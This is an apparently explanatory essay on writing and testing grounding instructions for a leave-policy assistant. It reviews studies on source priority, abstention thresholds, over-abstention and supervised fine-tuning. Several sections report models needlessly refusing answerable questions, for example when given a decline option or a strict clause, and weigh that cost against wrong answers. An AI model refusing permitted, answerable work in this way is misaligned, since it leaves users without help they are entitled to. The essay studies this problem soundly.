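The instruction is equally strong in both rows. At low confidence the model gives the document's answer anyway, so the instruction can change little. At high confidence the two answers are closely matched, so the wording can determine which one the model gives. The loose column also falls more steeply than the strict one, as GPT-4's curve did. The real loose instruction probably had a further effect, because it explicitly asked GPT-4 to use its own knowledge.

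For Tilbury Pumps, a strict instruction should therefore matter most for "Who approves my request?", because a model's training probably strongly favors an answer about line managers. It should hardly matter for the number of days, because training doesn't favor any particular figure for an invented company. A tester who uses only obscure facts may then conclude that the instruction does nothing.

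All of this concerns conflicts between two answers. When a model adds "plus public holidays", nothing in the document contradicts the addition, so experiments with altered answers don't measure how well an instruction prevents such additions.

### Presenting the document as somebody's statement

Another way to make a model less likely to give its own answer is to ask a question that this answer doesn't fit. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) tested several ways of making models follow their context and found that opinion-based prompts and counterfactual demonstrations worked best.

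An opinion-based prompt presents the context as a narrator's statement and asks for the narrator's view. According to *FaithfulRAG* (2025), this encourages the model to look for an outside perspective. For Tilbury Pumps, the prompt could attribute the policy to an invented personnel officer, Dana, and ask, "According to Dana, who approves requests for leave?" The model could answer the plain question from general knowledge about line managers, but it needs the text to answer the one about Dana, because only the text contains what Dana wrote.

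*Know Or Not* turned the idea into a general instruction. The instruction presents the context as facts about what someone thinks, and tells the model to answer as that person would, add no opinions beyond those stated, and cite the number of the fact it used. This wording suits opinions better than company rules. An employee may read "Dana believes that full-time staff get 23 days" as a personal view, so the assistant would have to remove "Dana believes that" before showing the answer.

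A counterfactual demonstration is a worked example in the prompt that gives an answer based on a false statement in its document. For example, the document might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the example would answer "Rome" when asked where the tower is. The statement has to be false to show the model which source to follow, because if it were true, the document and the model's own knowledge would lead to the same answer.

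Both methods date from a time when models often ignored the supplied text. Jeripity Venkata found that most recent models adopt a short false passage without any special framing, so they have less room to improve. The methods are still worth trying where a test shows that the model favours its own knowledge over the supplied text, such as after an earlier wrong reply.

### Source priority in newer models

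Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested the clause on disagreement with models mostly from 2025. They collected questions about news events and had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages for each: one supporting the true answer, one supporting a false answer and one that left the question open. The models then answered the same questions under different instructions:

- Baseline: use both the passage and your own knowledge, and if they conflict, give the answer you believe.
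- Passage-first: prefer the passage when the two conflict.
- Verify: check that the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, use it as the main basis for the answer, and abstain if it fails the check.
- Soft: weigh the passage against your own knowledge, and prefer your knowledge if the passage seems wrong.

The table gives the percentage of 902 questions on which each model adopted the false answer from the passage.

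| Model | Soft | Baseline | Verify | Passage-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.0 | 82.3 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | 90.7 | 79.2 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.5 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 92.2 | 97.0 |

These events happened after the models' training data ended, so their training seldom supplied an answer. The models mostly followed the passage even when told to give the answer they believed. The passage-first instruction made all five models adopt the passage's answer more often, but only o4-mini's rate had been low enough to rise much.

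The results were very different for older events, from 2020 to early 2024. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 42.7% of these questions under Baseline and 74.8% under Verify, while o4-mini's rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. Under Verify, o4-mini switched to the false answer on 976 questions and away from it on only six. For example, when asked whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini answered correctly without a passage. Given a passage naming Julián Castro, it still answered correctly under Baseline but answered Castro under Verify.

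Lai and Huang also separated the questions each model could answer correctly without a passage from those it could not. In all five models, Verify raised adoption more on the questions the model could answer. For GPT-5.1, adoption rose 37 points on those questions and 14 on the others. For DeepSeek-V3, it rose 16 points on those questions and almost none on the others. This fits the 2024 results for GPT-4, where the wording mattered most when the model had a strong answer of its own.

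The comparison has some weaknesses. Verify combines a check with a rule about priority, and Lai and Huang ran Passage-first only on the recent events, so the priority rule may not explain all of the rise on older events. Gemini both wrote the passages and judged the answers. A second model's judgments mostly matched Gemini's, but no person reviewed them. The passages were also short and had no named source, unlike a company policy.

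On true passages about the older events, the check lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 92.3% under Baseline to 62.5% under Verify, and nearly all of the lost answers became abstentions. A fluent false passage can easily pass a check for relevance and consistency, while asking models to judge trustworthiness seems to make them less likely to use good passages too. An assistant for the leave policy should therefore omit such a check, since the company has already decided that the policy is the authority.

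### Choosing a reply and writing one

Most of these experiments use questions with one short answer. A real assistant writes several sentences, and an instruction that works on short answers may be less effective on longer ones. The clearest evidence comes from a related problem, the use of remembered preferences. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested assistants that store facts about a user, such as a liking for very spicy food. A preference can be true and on topic but still wrong for the occasion, for example when the user is sharing a meal with someone who can't eat spicy food.

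GPT-5.5 generated pairs of situations for the test, and the researchers kept the 1,227 pairs that passed their automatic checks. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. Eight models first chose among four prepared replies, then wrote their own without seeing any options. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order, but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the prepared reply recommending house coffee, but in its own reply it advised skipping the urn and walking to another shop.

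The default instruction was to use memories when relevant. A stricter one explicitly distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies. The table shows each rate under the default instruction first, then under the stricter one. The rates of misuse and proper use come from the multiple-choice test. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the model's written answers used the preference in both situations.

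| Model | Misuse, % | Proper use, % | Used in both written answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 67.6 | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.7 → 7.9 | 71.2 → 66.0 | 71.0 → 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.3 → 12.0 | 76.0 → 68.9 | 83.6 → 85.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18.4 → 8.1 | 75.1 → 66.1 | 90.8 → 85.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 20.3 → 11.0 | 71.6 → 67.6 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9 → 19.0 | 78.9 → 80.3 | 75.1 → 72.5 |
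| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.0 → 15.2 | 76.4 → 72.4 | 81.3 → 84.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 57.4 → 39.0 | 75.1 → 69.6 | Not tested |

Under the stricter instruction, misuse of preferences in multiple choice fell in all eight models, but proper use also fell in seven. The gap between proper use and misuse measures how well a model tells when to use a preference. Claude Opus 5's gap went from 64.9 points to 64.0, so the instruction made it use preferences less often without making it better at judging when to use them. Grok 4.6 did get better at this, and its gap grew from about 18 points to about 31. A grounding instruction can be tested for the same effect by comparing the fall in ungrounded answers with the rise in needless refusals.

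Written answers changed less in four of the five models tested. GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations much less often than before, but still in more than half of the pairs. The rates for the others changed by less than 6 points, and two of them rose. A correct choice also did not predict a correct written answer. Under the default instruction, Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations for 719 of the pairs that could be compared, but used the preference in both written answers for 641 of those 719.

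Lu and colleagues suggest that the prepared replies help by showing the model the alternative, which it would otherwise have to generate itself. Listed answers could easily help with grounding in the same way. A model that picks "The payroll office" from a list may still add an unsupported condition when it writes its own answer, such as "The payroll office, once your line manager has agreed". A written answer can also contain many unsupported claims, while a multiple-choice question usually tests for one.

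This evidence is indirect, because it concerns preferences rather than documents, and multiple-choice and written answers were scored by different rules. A language model scored the written answers, and no person checked its scores. Still, anyone testing an instruction should test it on the kind of reply users will receive, rather than rely on multiple choice alone. When Monea and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to rely on its context, they measured the effect using a choice between two answers, so their result may be a poor guide to how the same instruction would affect a written reply.

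### Obeying the instruction and being right

A model that follows a grounding instruction perfectly will repeat whatever the document contains, including its mistakes. If the olanzapine document gives 300 mg, ten times the figure in the original, the model will report 300 mg. GPT-4 didn't repeat that figure, but its answer of 20 mg didn't match the original document either.

The purpose of a test determines whether adopting a supplied answer counts as success. Lai and Huang score every reply against the true answer, even when the instruction gives the passage priority, so a model that obeys the Passage-first instruction scores badly whenever the passage is false. A test of grounding would count the same replies as correct. When a test set contains altered documents, the tester can score each reply against both the document and the facts, and report both rates.

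Lai and Huang also tried the reverse of a grounding instruction, warning the models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and telling them to trust their own knowledge in a conflict. With this instruction, GPT-5.1 returned to the right answer on 546 of the 552 older questions where it had switched to the false one under Verify. The model could evidently still produce those answers, and the instruction determined whether it followed the passage or its own knowledge. Accuracy on true passages stayed within a point of Baseline for all five models. But on recent events, o4-mini adopted 75.2% of the false answers even with this instruction, because it usually didn't know the correct ones.

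This reversed instruction is better for questions about well-known events. But it would be harmful at Tilbury Pumps, because a model that relies on its own knowledge over the policy is more likely to send employees to their line managers.

A compromise is to have the model give the document's answer and add a warning when the answer looks wrong. This could help a reader who sees the 300 mg dose. It can't help with the outdated allowance of 23 days, because nothing in the model's training would suggest that the allowance is now 25. The warning is also an ungrounded claim by definition, so the instruction has to permit it explicitly and the graders have to count it separately.

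## Telling the model to decline when the text has no answer

A ban on outside knowledge doesn't specify what the model should write when the document has no answer. Suppose an employee asks the Tilbury assistant whether she can carry unused days into next year, and the document doesn't cover this. The assistant could break the ban and make up a rule, or it could repeat a rule that doesn't answer her question. The clause on declining gives it a way to respond to her without breaking the ban.

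The wording of the clause also sets how confident the model must be before it answers. "If the policy does not settle the question, say so" allows answers that take some inference, while "Answer only if you are certain" will probably make the model refuse some of those. Raising this threshold reduces ungrounded answers but increases over-abstention.

### Three ways to decline

The clause can ask for a blanket refusal, a partial answer that names the gap, or a request for the missing fact:

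| Clause | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| If the policy does not settle the question, reply only "I can't tell from the leave policy." | Can I carry unused days into next year? | I can't tell from the leave policy. |
| Answer the parts that the policy settles, and name what is missing. | How much leave do full-time staff get, and can we carry it over? | 23 paid days this year. The policy has no rule on carrying days over. |
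| If the answer depends on a fact about the employee, ask for it. | Can I take a paid day off on 1 June? | When did you start? During the first 90 days, staff may take unpaid leave only. |

A program can easily count blanket refusals, and a blanket refusal makes no claims that could be ungrounded. But it would not tell the employee in the second row about the 23 days. The partial answer is more useful but harder to grade, because somebody has to check the claim that "the policy has no rule on carrying days over" against the whole document.

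Asking the user for a fact only makes sense when she can supply it. An employee knows her own start date, but she may not know whether Tilbury lets staff carry days over. If the assistant asked her about that, she might guess, and the assistant could then treat her guess as a company rule.

Identifying why a passage can't answer a question is also harder than noticing that it can't. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions with passages that answered them and had language models add flaws, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or an ambiguous word. The models under test had to answer or give a code for the reason they couldn't. On single passages, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but its accuracy at identifying the reason was 54.1%. Models often gave "missing information" as the reason when the problem was something else. An assistant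 that makes this mistake may tell an employee that the policy has no rule when it has two that conflict.

### How the wording sets the threshold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured the threshold that one wording produced. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions without a document, first with four options and then with a fifth for declining. In the second prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

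GPT-4o answered 63.7% of questions correctly when it had to answer. When it could decline, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined 56.6%. The option to decline therefore reduced wrong answers by 22.9 points and right answers by 33.7 points. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least about 1.5 times as harmful as a needless refusal.

The model mainly declined the questions on which it had been less confident. The researchers adjusted its confidence to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions, then estimated that it was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77%. Around that point, the chance of a refusal fell gradually, by about 12 percentage points for each 10-point rise in confidence.

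Whether 77% is a sensible threshold depends on the harm that each mistake does. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer would be right, and let a wrong answer be $w$ times as harmful as a needless refusal. Answering then has an expected cost of $w(1-p)$, and declining has an expected cost of $p$, because a refusal is needless only when the answer would have been right. Answering is better when

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

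If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer is nine times as harmful, the threshold should be 90%. GPT-4o's 77% would suit a wrong answer that is a little over three times as harmful.

A prompt can also state the threshold as a number. In another part of the study, the researchers prompted models to estimate silently the chance that their answer was right, and to answer only if that chance exceeded a threshold between 0% and 100%. The models' refusals depended strongly on both the threshold and their own confidence. But the wording used for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases the researchers generated, 13 made Gemma decline more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, where it should have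 declined them all.

Models also differed on the "safe than sorry" wording. On the same questions, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B only 4%. A clause tuned for one model may therefore have almost no effect on another.

A direct instruction seems to work better than a hint. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool added a one-line notice when it had found no answer. Two models that generally followed such notices refused 92.5% of the unanswerable questions when the notice was a directive, 83.7% when it was an explanation and 29.2% when it was a soft warning. After the soft warning, they still tended to answer from the passages they had been given. A notice from a tool isn't the same as an instruction at the top of the prompt, but "say that the policy does not settle it" is probably a better clause than "be careful if the policy seems incomplete".

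### When the text answers a different question

A document on the wrong year or the wrong person is harder to reject than one with no relevant information, because it offers a plausible answer. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, tested this with 959 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with three short contexts, which would look like this at Tilbury Pumps:

| Context | Relation to a question about 2026 | Example |
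|---|---|---|
| Correct | True and about the right year | In 2026, full-time staff get 23 days. |
| Out of scope | True but about another year | In 2023, full-time staff got 21 days. |
| False | About the right year but untrue | In 2026, full-time staff get 21 days. |

The questions are about American state minimum wages, facts that vary with time or place, and people or things that share a name. Each has five options: the correct answer, the wrong answer that both the out-of-scope and the false contexts support, two other wrong answers and "Insufficient information".

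The researchers tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters: three versions of Qwen3, plus Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. Most of the results cover only the questions each model had already answered correctly without any context, between 388 and 512 of the 959. If a model then switched to the wrong answer, the context had misled it. But some of the original answers were lucky. When the researchers shuffled the options on a sample of 200 questions, only about 62% of the answers stayed correct.

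With no instruction on how to use the context, the out-of-scope context alone misled the models on 29.3% of questions, and the false context alone misled them on 75.4%. Among out-of-scope contexts, those involving shared names misled the models most often, at 73.6%. Adding the correct context reduced the overall out-of-scope rate to 0.9% and the false-context rate to 21.0%.

When the models were given one correct and one false passage, the false one misled them on 3.9% of questions if it came second and 38.1% if it came first. Both passages came after the question, so the first was also closer to it, and the results don't show whether the order or the closeness made the difference. Either way, a search system that ranks a false passage first may cause an error even if it ranks the correct one second.

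#### Whether the models noticed the mismatch

On the sample of 200 questions, the researchers separately asked each model whether a context applied to the question, regardless of whether it was true. The models accepted all the correct contexts and 96.0% of the false ones as applicable, as they should have. But they recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope contexts as not applicable, even though each one stated its date, place or subject. Gemma recognised 194 of the 200, and Llama recognised 65.

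Models chose the misleading answer less often when they recognised the mismatch, but they still chose it on 20.3% of the questions where they had correctly judged the out-of-scope context not applicable, compared with 66.1% of those where they had judged it applicable. The judgment and the answer came from separate requests, so a model that could spot the mismatch when asked may not have checked for it when answering. This is a reason to tell the assistant explicitly to check the year on a policy.

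#### What the instruction changed

Wang and colleagues then reran the questions with what they call a context-faithful instruction. They told the models to use only evidence that applied to the exact subject, time and conditions in the question, and not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge. If the applicable evidence was insufficient or conflicting, the models were to choose "Insufficient information". The table gives average percentages without the instruction and then with it.

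| Context | Response the instruction prescribes | Correct | Misled | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alone | Correct answer | 98.7 → 91.3 | 0.6 → 3.1 | 0.2 → 0.8 |
| Out of scope alone | Abstention | 56.8 → 7.0 | 29.3 → 15.1 | 12.2 → 77.9 |
| False alone | Misleading answer | 17.9 → 13.9 | 75.4 → 69.4 | 6.4 → 13.2 |
| Correct and out of scope | Correct answer | 98.8 → 93.8 | 0.9 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 2.0 |
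| Correct and false | Abstention | 77.1 → 42.3 | 21.0 → 12.6 | 1.7 → 44.5 |

The first row covers all 959 questions, and the other rows cover only those that the models could answer, or nearly answer, without context. The remaining responses in each row were the other two wrong answers.

The models were supposed to abstain when given only the out-of-scope context, so the fall in correct answers from 56.8% to 7.0% is less bad than it looks. The context didn't support those answers, so the models had either guessed them or drawn on what they learned in training. Tilbury Pumps would lose few such answers, because no model learned the company's leave rules in training.

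The remaining misled answers (15.1%) came largely from OLMo, which still chose the misleading option on 62.6% of questions. The other five models did so on 2.5% to 9.6%.

When the model is given only the false context, following the instruction leads to the wrong answer. The context appears to describe the right subject and date, so the model has to treat it as applicable, and the instruction forbids correcting it from outside knowledge. The 69.4% of answers that followed the false context therefore complied with the instruction, and the 13.9% that were correct violated it. Telling the model to decline when the text has no answer can't fix this, because the false context does contain an answer.

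The drop from 98.7% to 91.3% with the correct context alone is harder to justify. Abstention rose by less than a point, so over-abstention explains very little of the drop. Mostly, the models chose wrong options instead. This happened mainly with Qwen3 8B, which fell to 77.9% correct, and Qwen3 14B, which fell to 81.3%, while the other four models stayed at 93% or above. The study's counts imply that Qwen3 8B correctly answered about 95% of the questions whose answers it already knew, but only 66% of the rest. The cause is unclear, but a test that used only well-known facts would have missed most of the drop.

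The clause on conflicting evidence affected the models very differently. Given both the correct and the false context, Gemma abstained on 99.4% of questions and Qwen3 32B on 7.2%.

Wang and colleagues caution that their instruction changed the use of context and outside knowledge and the rule on abstention at once, so they can't isolate the effect of any single clause. They also did not test larger proprietary models or models that reason before answering. Real documents often leave the relevant year or place implicit, which may make a mismatch harder to notice than it was in their tests.

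### Declining when the text has the answer

The instruction in that study caused few needless refusals when the correct context was present, but other studies have found many more. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, wrote 54 answerable questions about invented companies and people, in Japanese with an English translation. Each came with at least eight passages, some of them irrelevant. The researchers also made 60 questions whose evidence was missing, contradictory or cut off. The prompt told the models to answer from the context and to state when they could not. These are some of the English results, in percentages:

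| Model | Correct abstention | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 93.3 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3 | 22.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest over-abstention rate of the 15 models, at 0.259 averaged over the two languages. Of the same 54 questions, it needlessly declined 8 in Japanese and 20 in English. These rates are rough because there were so few questions, and all the models are from 2025 or earlier.

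Claude was also the best at correctly abstaining, but only by a small margin. In English, it correctly declined two more of the 60 unanswerable questions than GPT-5 did, but needlessly declined 15 more of the answerable ones. On this mix of questions, Claude's behaviour would be preferable only if an ungrounded answer were more than 7.5 times as harmful as a needless refusal.

Llama did badly on both measures. Itai and colleagues suggest that weaker models decline because they can't work out the answer. Models also often declined when they received a large table in several shuffled pieces, even though the pieces contained all the evidence. A milder clause is unlikely to help in such cases, but keeping the table in one piece probably would.

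On RefusalBench, GPT-4o had a low rate of missed refusals but refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. The passages for these questions had slight flaws that a competent reader could resolve, such as wording with a second, less likely meaning. Across the models Muhamed and colleagues tested, those that missed fewer refusals generally made more needless ones, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two rates.

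That correlation is across different models, so a single model might still improve on both. In the other test, GPT-5 came close to Claude on correct abstention and made far fewer needless refusals. But nobody has solved the harder cases. The best score on RefusalBench, counting only refusals that gave the right reason, was 73.0% with one passage and 47.4% with several documents.

#### When an option to decline invites refusals

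Offering models a way to decline can also make them decline when there is an answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small commercial models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) sets of statements and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every question had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time.

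The same "Unknown" option had little effect on multiple-choice questions with four other answers. A random word such as "Cerulean" worked almost as well as "Unknown", and one model wrote that it would use the random word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers the refusals.

They also asked the models the declined questions again without the option to decline, and about 66% of the answers were correct. This figure overstates how many answers the models knew, because guessing gives 50% on true-or-false questions. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, 66% correct means that it knew about a third of them. A model that is right 66% of the time should still decline if a wrong answer is more than about twice as harmful as a needless refusal. The models' written reasoning is better evidence of needless refusal, because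 it had reached the correct conclusion in 40.6% of the cases where the final answer was "Unknown".

The effect probably extends to grounding, since these tasks also involve working out what follows from a supplied text. The effect was much weaker in the larger instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models. It is worth testing whether the clause stops the assistant from making inferences it could otherwise make on yes-or-no questions such as "Can I take a paid day off next week?"

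Large, recent models can still judge poorly when to decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined to answer, the Gemini models declined about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36.1% to 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Every model declined more often when a wrong answer replaced the correct one, but the increases were modest, and only two were statistically reliable. The rate depended far more on the model than on whether the correct answer was available.

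An instruction to abstain can have the same weakness. When *Dr. No* (2026) gave one to models that answer questions about images, their combined score for answering and declining improved on one test. The study attributes the gain to general caution, not to the models getting better at choosing which questions to decline.

### When needless refusals are worth accepting

Over-abstention can still be the right choice when errors do serious harm. Kumaran and colleagues note that a low-confidence answer to a high-stakes question, such as a medical one, usually does more harm than a refusal. If an invented drug dose is 50 times as harmful as a needless refusal, the formula above gives a threshold of 98%. A model that is right 95% of the time should then decline, although 19 of every 20 refusals will be needless.

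The strongest objection is that this treats the harm from a refusal as small and fixed. An employee who can't get an answer about carrying days over can ask the payroll office, but a nurse who needs a dose at night may have nobody to ask. Each refusal may also do more harm as refusals accumulate. If the assistant declines a third of ordinary questions, staff may stop using it and ask a general chatbot that doesn't have the policy.

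A refusal also does less harm if it gives the relevant rule and says what the text leaves out, because the employee can then ask a colleague one specific question. If the model only replies "I can't tell", she has to start again. More useful refusals justify a stricter threshold for answering, provided that the model correctly identifies what is missing.

### Tuning the clause on held-out questions

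The tester needs two sets of questions, one for choosing the wording of the instruction and one held out for the final check. All the questions about one document should go into the same set. Otherwise a wording that happens to suit one document, such as a leave policy, will also look good in the final check.

1. Fill both sets with answerable questions, including some that need inference or two rules, and with questions that the document does not settle. Add some where an old policy offers a tempting answer, and some that depend on a fact about the employee.
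2. Agree on $w$ before seeing any results. A practical way is to ask whoever is responsible for the assistant how many needless refusals they would accept to prevent one ungrounded answer.
3. Write several clauses, from mild to strict, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Include some paraphrases, because one wording may fail on a particular model.
4. Run every clause on the first set. Count ungrounded answers and needless refusals, and weight them by the mix of questions that real users ask.
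5. Pick the clause with the lowest total cost, which is $w$ times the ungrounded answers plus the needless refusals. Then run it once on the held-out set, next to the old prompt.

Here is an invented example for 1,000 real questions, of which 900 are answerable:

| Clause | Ungrounded answers | Needless refusals | Cost at $w=1$ | Cost at $w=5$ | Cost at $w=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 18 | 123 | 543 | 2,118 |
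| "If the policy does not settle the question, say so." | 61 | 45 | **106** | 350 | 1,265 |
| "Answer only if you can quote a rule that settles the question." | 39 | 108 | 147 | **303** | 888 |
| "If you have any doubt, decline." | 23 | 270 | 293 | 385 | **730** |

Each clause is best for some value of $w$. Moving from the second to the third prevents 22 ungrounded answers but adds 63 needless refusals, so it is worthwhile only if $w$ exceeds about 2.9. Moving from the third to the fourth is worthwhile only if $w$ exceeds about 10. Any value between 3 and 10 leads to the third clause, so the tester doesn't need a precise value of $w$.

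If even the strictest clause leaves too many ungrounded answers, the tester can state the consequences of an error. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses an extreme version, in which the user claims that mistakes will lead to prison. It is more sensible to try a plain, true statement first, such as "Staff book holidays based on your answers".

The held-out set gives a fair check only if the tester uses it once. A tester who rewrites the clause after a disappointing result and runs the same questions again has started tuning the clause to those questions.

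The clause needs another check whenever the model or the rest of the prompt changes, and both sets should include some longer conversations. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that a confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points when the evidence was neutral. An insistent user raised the rate for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, by 41.3 points. The insistent users also asked the model to confirm a claim, so pressure may not be the only reason for the rise. But a clause tuned only on opening questions could easily be too weak after the assistant has made a mistake, or too strict once an employee starts to argue.

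## How supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to follow an instruction

A grounding instruction works only on a model that has learned to follow instructions. Training starts with pretraining, the longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A model that has had only this stage is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reply.

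### What a base model does with an instruction

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* showed how GPT-3, a base model, responded to a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain gravity. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for. One response gave four multiple-choice options without choosing one, although GPT-3 answered the question about half the time.

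Suppose a base model receives the Tilbury Pumps leave policy, an instruction to use only that policy, and the question "Can I carry unused days into next year?" These invented continuations are all plausible:

| Continuation | Kind of document it resembles |
|---|---|
| "Can I take leave in my first 90 days? Who approves my request?" | A list of questions |
| "4. Staff may carry over up to five days." | A longer version of the policy |
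| "Yes, up to five days." | A help page for staff |
| "I can't tell from the leave policy." | A reading test with answers |

An instruction changes the probabilities of possible continuations because it is a clue to what kind of document the model is continuing. But pretraining doesn't specifically make a continuation that follows the instruction the most likely one. Worked examples in the prompt can help. Ouyang and colleagues got much better replies from GPT-3 by putting a few before the request.

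### One training item, token by token

Before SFT, a program puts each prompt and its target reply into a chat template, a fixed layout with special tokens that mark where each part begins and ends:

| Part, in order | Content | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| System message | The grounding instruction and the leave policy | No |
| User's message | "Can I carry unused days into next year?" | No |
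| Reply | "I can't tell from the leave policy." | Yes |
| End marker | A special token that closes the reply | Yes |

Training on the end marker teaches the model to stop after its reply, whereas a base model might go on to write the next question. The assistant needs the same template in use, because the model has learned to reply after those markers.

The loss is a number that measures how unlikely the model found the target reply:

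$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token in the item. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in the prompt, so they add nothing to the sum, and 1 for tokens in the reply. For a reply token $y_t$, $x$ is the whole prompt, including the context, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the target reply before $y_t$. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the complete target reply.

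Masking the prompt out of the loss matters a great deal when the prompt contains a long document. With a 2,500-token document, the average length in FACTS Grounding, and a 50-token reply, 98% of the terms in an unmasked loss would come from the document. The model would then be trained mostly to predict the text of leave policies rather than to answer questions about them. Masked tokens are still part of the input, and training can still change how they are processed, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

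Suppose that, for the first token of the reply, the model gives "I" a probability of 0.2, "Yes" 0.7 and "Many" 0.1. The target is "I", so the loss for this token is $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$. If training raises the probability of "I" to 0.6, the loss falls to $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$, and it would reach zero only at a probability of 1.

To see which way training pushes, it helps to know that the model first gives each possible token $k$ a score $z_k$ and then converts the scores to probabilities $p_k$. The slope of the loss for each score is

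$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y_t],$$

where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for any other. That gives $-0.8$ for "I", $0.7$ for "Yes" and $0.1$ for "Many". Moving each score against its slope raises "I" and lowers the other two, "Yes" most of all because the model had favoured it. If training could move the scores directly by the full amount of the slope, one step would change the probabilities to 50%, 39% and 10%.

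In practice, training changes the weights that produce the scores:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the slope of the loss for every weight, and the learning rate $\eta$, a small number, sets the size of the step. Each step usually uses the average gradient over a batch of items. The same weights process every prompt, so a step on the carry-over question also affects replies about contracts or patient records. This is why a model can learn a general behaviour from a limited number of items, and why SFT can have side effects.

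### How the instruction comes to control the reply

So far this explains how a model could learn to decline, but not how it could learn to decline *when told to*. That depends on what else is in the training data. Consider two items with the same context and question:

| | Item with the instruction | Item without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | If the policy does not settle the question, reply only "I can't tell from the leave policy." | None |
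| Context | The leave policy | The leave policy |
| Question | Can I carry unused days into next year? | Can I carry unused days into next year? |
| Target reply | I can't tell from the leave policy. | Many employers allow about five days, but the policy doesn't mention it. |

The target starts with "I" in one item and "Many" in the other, and only the instruction predicts which is right. A model that ignored the instruction would give both prompts the same probabilities. At best, it could give each token 50%, for a loss of $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$ every time. A model that uses the instruction can bring the loss close to zero on both items. The gradient therefore favours changes that make the instruction's tokens influence the reply.

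*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier research with a matching result, that SFT sharpens a model's attention on instruction tokens. (Attention is the part of the calculation that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next.)

Now suppose that both items have the target "I can't tell from the leave policy." Because the target is the same with or without the instruction, a model can bring the loss to zero by always declining, and training doesn't reward it for using the instruction. The model may then learn to decline whether or not the instruction is present.

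Between these extremes, the pressure depends on the mix. If a share $a$ of the items have the instruction and the rest don't, a model that ignores it can do no better at the deciding token than an average loss of

$$-a\log a - (1-a)\log(1-a).$$

| Share of items with the instruction | Lowest average loss when ignoring it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 |

These losses are also the most that a model can gain by using the instruction. A team that trains only on grounded replies, each with the same grounding instruction, is in the bottom row. Its model may do very well on a test that always includes the instruction. The team won't discover that the instruction doesn't control the model's behavior until somebody removes it and the model behaves the same way.

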